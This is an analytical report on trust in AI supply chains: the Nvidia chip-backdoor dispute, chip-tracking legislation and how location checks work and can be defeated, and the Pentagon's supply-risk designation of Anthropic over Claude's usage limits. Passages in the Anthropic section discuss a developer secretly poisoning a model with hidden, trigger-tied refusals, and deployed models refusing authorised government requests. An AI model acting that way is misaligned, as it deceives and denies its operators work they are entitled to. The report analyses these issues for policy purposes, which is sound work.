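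The CAC's notice gave two grounds for suspicion: American legislators had called for exported chips to carry tracking functions, and unnamed American AI experts had said that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The first point was accurate, since members of Congress had introduced such a bill in May, but Congress had not passed it, and it concerned later exports. The CAC did not describe any test of an H20. It may have withheld technical evidence, as it may have done with Micron, but what it published shows only that Americans had discussed adding such functions.

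Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, argued on the company's blog that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent weakness that hackers could exploit. He cited the Clipper chip, a US encryption chip of the 1990s that gave officials backdoor access and turned out to have security flaws. He did not object to software for finding or wiping a lost phone, because the owner chooses to use it.

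A company would deny having a backdoor whether or not it had one, so a denial is weak evidence. Nvidia's commercial interest is better evidence, because customers everywhere would leave if somebody found a kill switch in its chips. That interest would count for less if the US government ordered the company to add one.

Governments can sometimes track hardware without the maker's help. In August 2025 Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of servers that they thought were likely to end up in China. Some trackers were in the packaging and others were inside the servers. The trackers did not affect the accelerators, but Chinese buyers now had a documented case of American officials hiding devices in AI hardware.

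### State-funded data centres and the H200

After questioning one chip, China restricted foreign AI chips more broadly. In November 2025 Reuters reported that officials had told new data centre projects with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips they had installed or cancel any they had ordered. Officials would decide case by case on projects that were further along.

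These limits apply to every foreign maker, and passing a test does not exempt a chip. They suggest a concern about supply, or about foreign governments' control of suppliers, more than about a particular flaw. The 30% threshold also follows the cost of replacing the chips, not the danger of a backdoor, which would be just as great in a nearly finished data centre.

The H200, a considerably more powerful accelerator than the H20, shows how quickly both governments can change position. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. In January 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule that provided for case-by-case review of applications and required an independent US laboratory to confirm the chips' performance before export. There is no sign that anyone has tampered with a chip during this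 testing, but a Chinese buyer who fears tampering would notice that the rule adds a stop in the United States.

Chinese customs officials at first told agents that the H200 could not enter the country, according to Reuters. Two weeks later Reuters reported that Beijing had approved purchases by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, with conditions still to be settled. If the CAC had found a backdoor in the H20, the government probably would not have approved a more powerful chip from the same designer six months later. It may have accepted a risk for private companies that it would not accept for the state, or used the security question as leverage in trade talks.

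The United States was still allowing H200 sales case by case in December 2026, as Faisal (2026) notes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Its checks on buyers have attracted criticism. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* summarises a New York Times investigation into two companies with permission to buy H200s. Reporters found empty offices at the companies' addresses, and their executives had links to firms under US sanctions for supplying the Chinese military. If licensing officials cannot tell who is buying, legislators have more reason to want checks that continue after the sale.

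### The Chip Security Act

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the indictment added urgency to the Chip Security Act, a chip-tracking bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a week later, on 26 March. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), its chairman, Brian Mast, said that if the United States was going to export advanced chips, it needed confidence that the Chinese military would not get them.

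The original bill required location verification, a technical or physical means of confirming where an exported chip is. The committee's version requires a "chip security mechanism" and leaves the Commerce Secretary to choose which kinds to accept. The main options are:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
- periodic attestations by a company that it can account for all its chips;
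- a signal sent to the chip, whose response helps confirm where it is.

(A company's attestation here is a signed business statement, unlike the technical report that a chip produces about its own software.)

The bill's timetable became slower and its requirements looser as it moved through Congress. The table compares the original bill, the committee's version and the text that the bill's sponsor offered for the annual defence bill. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) describes the first two, and the third is *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (US House of Representatives, 2026).

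| | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee text | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mechanisms | Within 180 days | Within one year, "to the maximum extent practicable" | Within one year, as far as the Secretary's own report recommends |
| Reports of failed checks and tampering | Within 180 days | The final rule, due within one year, must require them | The final rule, due within one year, may require them |
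| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| Use of stronger mechanisms | The Secretary must require suitable ones | The Secretary may require them within two years of the study | The same |

Under the June text, the Secretary must also report to Congress within 210 days and propose regulations within 270. If the president signed the bill at the end of December 2026, the first mechanisms would be due a year later, and stronger ones might not arrive until the end of 2030. Rehman considers this schedule far too slow and suspects that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines.

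Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, which gives a smuggler time to prepare. One of the 2026 prosecutions supports this objection. According to *Pass the Chip Security Act*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, the defendants allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to move labels from one machine to another. This could fool an inspector who counts boxes and reads labels more easily than one who authenticates each chip.

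Company attestations would be of little use to most Chinese buyers. Under the June text, the company signing must have its headquarters in the United States, be owned by a company that does, or satisfy the Secretary that it is reliable. An American company must also show that it keeps continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. A Chinese operator would probably have to choose between foreign-supervised audits and location signals, and Beijing could forbid both. If it did, the act might end legal sales of covered chips to China without banning them, unless the Secretary found another mechanism or waived the requirement.

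The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist and one of the bill's sponsors, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions that of course the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions.

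Foster's account is second-hand, but Nvidia's products make it plausible. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country a chip is in. This suggests that the CAC was right to call some of the technology mature. It does not contradict Nvidia's denial over the H20, because a company may be able to build a function without having secretly installed it.

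The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December 2026 that the House's final version of the defence bill included the act and that Congress was likely to pass the bill within days. Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026) also reported that the bill included language from the act. The bill was not yet law on that date, and its wording may differ from the June amendment.

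The same defence bill contains the AI Overwatch Act, which would stop sales of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell line to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment. A single law would then interrupt China's chip supply, make it harder for China to produce replacements and introduce tracking. Beijing denounced the three measures as a threat to global supply chains when legislators moved to add them to the bill in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

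### How a signal confirms location

The signal-based check relies on the speed of light. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the accelerator a random number. The accelerator signs the number with a private key stored inside the chip and sends the signed number back. The server checks the signature, which shows that the right chip answered, and measures how long the answer took. The number is new each time, so nobody can record an answer in advance.

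No signal travels faster than about 300 km per millisecond. If a round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip can be at most 300 × *t* / 2 km away. For example, if the answer arrives within 10 ms, the chip is within 1,500 km. The true distance is usually much shorter, because light covers only about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, cables rarely run straight, and the chip needs time to calculate its signature.

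| Round trip | Absolute limit on distance | Limit if the whole route is optical fibre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 150 km | 100 km |
| 5 ms | 750 km | 500 km |
| 10 ms | 1,500 km | 1,000 km |
| 20 ms | 3,000 km | 2,000 km |

A smuggler can make a chip seem farther from the landmark by delaying its answer, but cannot make it seem closer. Placing another computer beside the landmark does not help, because that computer lacks the private key and would have to forward the question to the real chip. If the smuggler extracts the key, the check fails, because any computer near the landmark can then answer in place of the chip. The check is therefore no more reliable than the chip's protection against side-channel and fault-injection attacks.

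How well the check works also depends on geography. If a landmark in Singapore receives an answer within 10 ms, the chip cannot be in mainland China, which is more than 1,500 km away. A landmark in Hanoi, about 140 km from the Chinese border, would need an answer in less than a millisecond to rule out a chip on the other side. A data centre that really is in Hanoi might routinely fail that test with an ordinary connection. Several landmarks in different directions can narrow the area but do not solve the problem close to a border.

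A late or missing answer proves much less than a prompt one. Suppose that smugglers have diverted 1% of 100,000 exported chips and that all 1,000 fail the check. If network faults also make 2% of the other 99,000 fail, only about a third of the 2,980 alarms will involve smuggling. An operator that keeps its accelerators off the internet for security would also look suspicious. The June amendment allows for this by giving companies reasonable time to verify or repair a mechanism before they report a failure.

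### Whether a location check is a backdoor

The CAC was wrong to treat tracking and backdoors as the same problem. A backdoor is hidden by definition, so a location check that a public law requires and the maker documents is not one. A well-built check also works by signing a random number, which gives nobody access to the model, its data or the chip's controls.

Over time, the answers still reveal how many chips an operator has, roughly where they are and when they are online. Under the June text, the Commerce Secretary may keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. A military planner would find that record useful, and even a company with no military customers might not want a foreign government to have it.

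The functions that American legislators have discussed differ mainly in what happens to the chip:

| Function | What the other side learns | What happens to the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Site audit | How many chips are there, and whatever else the inspector sees | Nothing |
| Location signal | Roughly where the chip is, and that it is online | Nothing |
| Geofencing | Possibly nothing | It stops or slows down outside an approved area |
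| Remote disabling | Whether the command worked | It stops when somebody sends the command |
| Operating licence | That the chip has asked for permission | It may not connect, or may stop, without a valid licence |

Only the last three functions threaten supply continuity. A smuggled chip that fails a location check keeps running, so the check is less useful to the United States but also less dangerous to the buyer.

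The June text addresses this fear directly but incompletely. Nothing in the section may "be construed to direct" the Secretary to require a kill switch or geofencing, to require physical changes to hardware for location verification, or to meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity. But this wording does not forbid the Secretary from requiring a kill switch, and the same passage preserves the Secretary's powers under other laws. A flat prohibition would have reassured foreign buyers more.

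They also have reasons to expect later requirements to go further. The study of stronger mechanisms may cover any method for preventing unauthorised use of a chip, which could include switching it off. Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs, and the licence would be verified before a chip could connect. Whoever issued the licences would then have power over chips that customers had already paid for. The Chinese argument that location checks may lead to remote control is therefore a reasonable prediction about American law, although Nvidia is not known to have sold any chip that can be controlled remotely.

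Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* makes a separate objection. It argues that the required location features could unintentionally make American chips less secure for all their users. Any code that accepts messages from outside gives attackers something to probe. The drafters of the June text accept this possibility, since the study must consider whether each method would introduce new vulnerabilities. The seriousness of the risk depends on the design, because a small program that only signs numbers is much easier to review than a management tool with access to the whole machine.

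If the US government ordered Nvidia to disable its accelerators abroad, a signed firmware update would be a more powerful tool than a location check, and Nvidia can already issue one. A Chinese operator worried about such an order would therefore gain little by avoiding only location checks.

China's own test specification, T/CSAC 024-2025, requires every accelerator to have a unique identity. Tracking also requires one, because the landmark has to identify which chip answered. The specification recommends an identity certificate as well, which is close to what a signed answer requires. Chinese buyers want this identity to detect counterfeit and swapped chips, and American officials want it to detect smuggling. Removing it to prevent tracking would make it harder for buyers to detect tampering.

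The two sides could in principle agree on a check that limits what each has to trust. The maker could publish the code, an independent laboratory could confirm that it only signs numbers, and the operator could run it on a separate connection that can't carry updates or commands. The landmarks could belong to a company in a third country and report only whether a chip was inside the agreed area. Engineers could build most of this, but a government that wants nobody abroad to know where its chips are would still refuse.

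### Rented chips in third countries

A location check cannot show who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent accelerators in Malaysia over the internet, and the landmark will correctly confirm that the chips have never left the country. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule aimed at this practice. ChinaTechNews' *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the bureau found an "unacceptable risk of diversion" in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Exporting advanced chips to these countries now requires a licence.

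The rule took effect immediately, with 60 days for comments. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that the rule also makes it harder for data centres elsewhere to give Chinese companies remote access, and for Chinese chip designers to work with TSMC. American technology companies may qualify for exceptions to the licence requirement. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which the Commerce Department would normally draft.

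US officials were already worried that Chinese companies had been able to buy servers with Blackwell chips legally through subsidiaries outside China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*). In that case too, the chips could be at the location listed in the paperwork.

The November rule extends the trust problem to operators that are neither American nor Chinese. A Malaysian data centre that has never smuggled anything now depends on American licences for new accelerators. It may also have to identify its customers and their owners. Anyone assessing supply continuity in Kuala Lumpur would therefore have to consider many of the questions that the 2024 clause raised in Beijing.

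Enforcing the rule could also require more intrusive information than a chip's location. An operator would need records of its customers, and perhaps of their workloads, to show that no Chinese company is renting its accelerators. If the American government regularly asked for those records, a foreign customer would have more reason to worry than it has about a signal that reveals only the distance to a server.

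### Market share and the difficulty of switching

Nvidia has lost much of its position in China, though estimates of the loss depend on what is counted. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in October 2025 that the company's share of China's market for advanced chips had fallen from 95% to zero. According to figures from the research firm IDC that Reuters reported in 2026, Nvidia supplied about 55% of the accelerator cards delivered in China during 2025, and Chinese makers supplied about 41%.

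Both numbers can be roughly right. Huang was talking about new sales of advanced chips at a time when the H20 trade had largely stopped, while IDC counted a whole year and a wider range of products. Huang was also arguing for looser controls, so he had a reason to choose the most dramatic figure. IDC counted cards, and a Chinese card may do less work than an Nvidia one, so the Chinese share of computing power was probably smaller than its share of cards.

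Buying a domestic chip is also easier than moving a model to it. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Training kept failing even after Huawei sent engineers, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's for inference. The newspaper's sources blamed unstable chips, slow chip-to-chip connections and weaker software.

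Training is the harder case because thousands of accelerators must work together for weeks, and one fault can interrupt them all. An operator that only runs a finished model can usually move one server at a time. In January 2026, Z.ai released an image generator that it said it had trained entirely on Huawei hardware. Image generators usually need much less computing power than the largest language models, so this shows that training on Huawei hardware can work, but not that it works at every scale.

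### Controls, security reviews and industrial policy

The fall in Nvidia's market share has at least three possible causes. American controls kept its best chips out, Chinese security warnings discouraged companies from buying the permitted ones, and Beijing wanted domestic makers to grow in any case. Each of these would reduce Nvidia's share, so market share alone cannot show how much each contributed.

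Nvidia could not legally ship Blackwell chips to China because of American export controls. For the H20, Chinese policy limited sales more than American policy did from July 2025, when the US government was prepared to license the chip but Chinese officials discouraged purchases. The same was true of the H200 in early January 2026, when the US allowed sales but Chinese customs blocked the chips.

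But American policy had helped to produce that reaction. The US government blocked the H20 in April 2025 and in July promised to allow it again, which showed Chinese operators that they could lose access to a permitted chip at short notice. Even an operator that was sure Nvidia's chips were clean would have had a good reason to develop an alternative. Beijing could therefore argue for alternatives on the grounds of supply continuity, without evidence of a backdoor.

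Industrial policy explains some details better than security concerns do. China was promoting domestic chips long before the United States restricted AI accelerators in October 2022, and banning chips from every foreign maker in state-funded data centres gives Huawei and its domestic rivals guaranteed customers. The ban would also make sense to an official who feared American control. Beijing may have had both motives, and the public record does not show how much weight it gave to each.

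Lifting the controls would therefore restore only part of the lost trust. Deliveries would become more reliable, smuggling would lose most of its profit, and Congress would have less reason to require tracking. But Chinese operators would remember how quickly the supply had stopped, and domestic makers would still want protection from Nvidia. Location checks without looser controls would probably reduce trust further, because Chinese buyers would accept more exposure without getting more chips. The June amendment allows the Commerce Secretary's report to recommend more flexible controls for chips that carry a security mechanism. If Congress kept that provision and the Secretary used it, foreign buyers would have some reason to accept the checks.

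## Whether a supplier's own limits on use count as a supply chain risk

On 3 March 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, designated the American company Anthropic a supply chain risk. The dispute began because Anthropic would not allow two military uses of its Claude models, not because of foreign ownership or a tampered product. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported that Anthropic was the first US company to publicly receive this label under the procurement laws concerned. Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments.

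The Pentagon relied on two statutes. Two federal courts have since reviewed one designation each and reached opposite results.

### The contract and the disputed uses

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes most of the history as undisputed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for defence work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The policy was purely contractual because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it on Pentagon systems and could not see how the military used the model.

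In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" on a new platform. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing surveillance law was not written for what AI makes possible. The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The Pentagon objected to a company deciding which lawful uses the military could make of a product.

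On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February.

### What the government barred

The government then took three steps, which differed greatly in scope:

- On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase it out.
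- About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and wrote that no military contractor, supplier or partner could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.
- On 3 March Hegseth made the formal designations. They excluded Anthropic from Pentagon systems and from contractors' work on them, and officials had 180 days to remove its products.

Under the formal designations, an aircraft maker could not use Claude in its Pentagon work but could still use it to answer airline customers' questions. Hegseth's announcement barred such a company from buying anything from Anthropic, but the government later conceded in court that he had no statutory basis for that wider ban.

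### The two statutes

Congress passed 10 U.S.C. 3252 in 2010 out of concern that a globalised technology industry left military systems open to attack. The Pentagon's contracting memo describes this older power, which covers sensitive military systems. Congress added 41 U.S.C. 4713 in 2018 as part of a law covering federal agencies more widely. The D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) explains how the newer power works.

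| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| To what end | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the product or its information |
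| Systems covered | National security systems and technology bought for them | Information technology products that an agency uses |
| Who decides | The Secretary of Defense | The head of the agency |
| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Notice | To congressional committees, with the alternatives considered; none to the supplier beforehand | To the supplier, with a chance to respond; the agency head may delay it for an urgent national security interest |
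| Court | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit only, within 60 days of notice |

The wording matters because Anthropic is easier to describe as "any person" than as an "adversary", and "manipulate" is a broader word than "subvert". But Congress put "manipulate" at the end of a list that starts with sabotage, so a judge could read it as covering only similar conduct.

The last row of the table shows why there are two cases. Anthropic filed both on 9 March, one in San Francisco and one in Washington.

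### The San Francisco ruling

Lin first blocked all three government actions temporarily, on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

She held that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252. In her reading, Congress meant the definition to cover covert acts, such as hidden malicious code, not openly stated positions on contract terms. She reasoned that if a company could become a potential adversary by asking questions or bargaining stubbornly, the limits Congress put on the Secretary's power would mean nothing.

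Lin also found little factual basis for the Pentagon's fears. Its case rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who had been negotiating with Anthropic. Michael warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not reach a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and that a new version replaced the old one only after the Pentagon had tested and approved it. The government did not dispute this, but argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version.

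Research on hidden flaws partly supports that second argument, because a developer that controls the training process can in principle hide behaviour that testers will miss. The government did not submit evidence that the Pentagon's own tests would miss such behaviour. The argument also applies to every AI developer, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. That left its claim that it could not trust Anthropic in particular.

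According to Lin, the official reason for that distrust violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public. She thought the government's other conduct was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had considered compelling Anthropic to supply Claude, and the day after the formal designation Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

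The procedure was faulty as well. The Pentagon's rules require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, and this one came from Michael. He said that a reorganisation had given his office the task, but nobody had changed the rules. Hegseth told Congress that less intrusive measures were unavailable but did not discuss any. Lin also ruled that a domestic company with substantial federal business was entitled to advance notice, because the government had shown no urgency.

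Anthropic won only part of its case. Lin rejected its claim that the president had violated the separation of powers and ruled for several agencies that had not taken part or had taken only interim steps. She also stressed that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

In April, the appeals court in Washington had declined to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the order in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a limited financial risk to one company against court interference in military procurement during an active conflict. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the Pentagon reconsidered its decision and reaffirmed it on 3 June. Anthropic also challenged the reaffirmation,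 and the court combined the two petitions.

On 25 September the court ruled 2 to 1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. The majority's reasoning about the risk had four steps:

1. Anthropic accepts that it builds restrictions into Claude that prevent some tasks.
2. On more than one occasion, these restrictions stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.
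3. A dispute had arisen over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in a current overseas military operation, which left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would perform when needed.
4. The Pentagon therefore "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block functions that the Pentagon considered necessary and allowed by the contract, as quoted by Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

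The last step closely follows the wording of section 4713, under which a person creates a risk by manipulating a product's design to deny or disrupt its use. On this reasoning, the developer's motive matters little, because the military would lose a function even if the developer blocked it out of a sincere belief that it was dangerous.

Lin's account of the incidents the government cited in California makes the second and third steps look weaker. One refusal affected the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency that was using the commercial version of Claude instead of the government one, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. In the overseas operation, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about how the military was using Claude, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company didn't object to that use. Reassurance after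 the fact still doesn't remove the Pentagon's uncertainty about the next operation, when a commander may not have time to ask.

The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It held that the Pentagon had notified the company promptly and given it a fair chance to contest the exclusion. On free speech, it held that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company favours more regulation of AI. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority said it was for the president and the Secretary to balance the competing risks.

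Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse traces her disagreement to the definition of supply chain risk. Its summary says she thought Anthropic did meet the definition, but a "not" is almost certainly missing, because that view would have supported the majority. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing she sharply criticised Hegseth's decision, while Katsas stressed that the model was unpredictable and Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

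### How far the rulings conflict

Both courts could be right about the definitions, because a company might be "any person" who could manipulate a product without being an "adversary" who might subvert a system. Lin also reviewed the two social media announcements, which were broader and more openly hostile than the formal decision before the D.C. Circuit.

The wording only partly explains why Lin and the majority disagreed. Lin found no good reason to suspect Anthropic of planning to interfere with its models, while the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk. She thought the government had punished public criticism, but they thought it had responded to a refused contract term. They also disagreed about whether notice after the decision was enough. On these points, judges will tend to agree with the majority if they largely accept a defence department's predictions,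 and with Lin if they look for evidence behind them.

### Where the cases stand

Neither case is over. Lin decided every claim in her August order but left the exact relief to a separate order. She refused the government's request to pause the permanent injunction for a week. The government can appeal her ruling. It had already appealed her temporary March order, and both sides had agreed to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

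On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. Bot Mutiny's blog post *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that the petition relies partly on the conflict with Lin's ruling and also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required. The court had not decided by late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast.

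For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Under Lin's ruling, it cannot stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. She also found that eight other agencies acted unlawfully when they responded to the president's announcement by ordering staff to stop using Claude.

### Ability to interfere or intent to sabotage

Supporters of the designation argue that soldiers who rely on a model are in the same danger whether it fails because of an enemy's hidden code or its developer's principles. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling in Anthropic PBC*, a statement from a think tank that backed the government in court, argues that Lin gave too little weight to this operational uncertainty. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals court there was a "very real prospect of new red lines",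 according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). On this view, a supplier's nationality is irrelevant because an American developer can alter its next model as easily as a Chinese one can.

Taken literally, that definition covers almost every AI developer. Even a company that accepted "all lawful uses" could add a refusal to its next version, deliberately or through careless training. An agency head would then have a legal basis for excluding whichever supplier they chose. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, raises a related objection in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

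Supporters can answer that willingness mattered as well as ability, and that Anthropic, unlike other suppliers, had shown what it was willing to do by building restrictions into its models and holding out over the contract. For them, Anthropic's openness does not rule out the risk, since a company that publicly believes a use is wrong has a motive to prevent it. Anthropic also trains Claude to follow a written set of principles, so its views can affect the model's behaviour even if nobody at the company intends to obstruct the military.

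Those who would limit the term to sabotage reply that a saboteur does not normally announce its objections, negotiate for months and offer to help the customer move to another supplier, as Anthropic did. A buyer who knows the limits can plan around them or refuse to sign. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued in court that the Pentagon could stop doing business with the company. Swingle replied that the Pentagon had to act quickly. The government also argued in California that ordinary purchasing rules would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. Michael's memo had not mentioned this problem, and Lin thought existing rules could handle it.

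The two definitions give different answers for different kinds of limit:

| Limit | Effect on the user | If risk means the ability to degrade a system | If risk means sabotage by an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prohibition in the contract | None until the parties disagree about it | Not a risk by itself, but possible evidence of what the developer may do next | Not a risk |
| A refusal that the developer built in and disclosed | The model declines a known type of task | A risk if the agency needs that task | Not a risk |
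| A refusal that the developer hid in a new version | The model declines or does poor work without warning | A risk | Probably a risk if the developer meant to obstruct the agency |
| A refusal that training caused by accident | The same | A risk | Not a risk |

The models in the middle two rows may behave identically. An agency can tell them apart only by what the developer disclosed, so its view of the developer's honesty matters under either definition.

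China's software supply chain standard classifies restricted functions as a supply relationship risk rather than a technical one, so an assessor can record that a supplier limits what its product does without accusing it of tampering. Neither American definition has an equivalent category, so the Pentagon had to describe a disagreement about permitted uses in language that Congress wrote for sabotage.

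### Consequences for developers and the agencies that use their models

A developer that wants to keep safety limits can make them easier for a government to assess. It can list every refusal it deliberately trained into the government version, promise not to change a version after delivery, and give the agency time to test each new one. It can also agree in advance on who will settle disputes about what the contract allows, so that an urgent operation doesn't wait for a phone call. These steps would probably satisfy a court that asks about sabotage, but they might not satisfy one that follows the D.C. Circuit, because the majority there gave weight to the refusal of the contract term itself.

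Refusing can cost a supplier a lot of revenue. Anthropic estimated that the full set of restrictions would cut its defence-related revenue by 50% to 100% and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, though this estimate includes the wider ban that the government no longer defends. To avoid such losses, a smaller developer that depended on federal contracts might drop a limit it considered necessary for safety. Supporters of the designation would see that as the military getting the product it needs, while critics would see it as the government using a security power to win a contract dispute.

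Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, by lawyers at Blank Rome, suggests that contractors also consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. The law does not require this for unrelated work, but a company may find it simpler than proving that Claude had no part in anything it delivered to the Pentagon.

An agency that relies on one model can lose it if the developer restricts its use or if the agency's own government excludes the developer. The Pentagon needed up to 180 days to remove Claude. As with chips, an agency needs a substitute it has already tried. A second supplier helps less if it sets similar limits to the first.

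Agencies can test for unwanted refusals by giving each new version a set of authorised requests before installing it. As with sampling chips, about 300 requests of one type give a 95% chance of exposing a refusal that occurs at random 1% of the time. Such tests could still miss a refusal tied to a secret trigger, so a cautious agency would also keep the last version it trusted.
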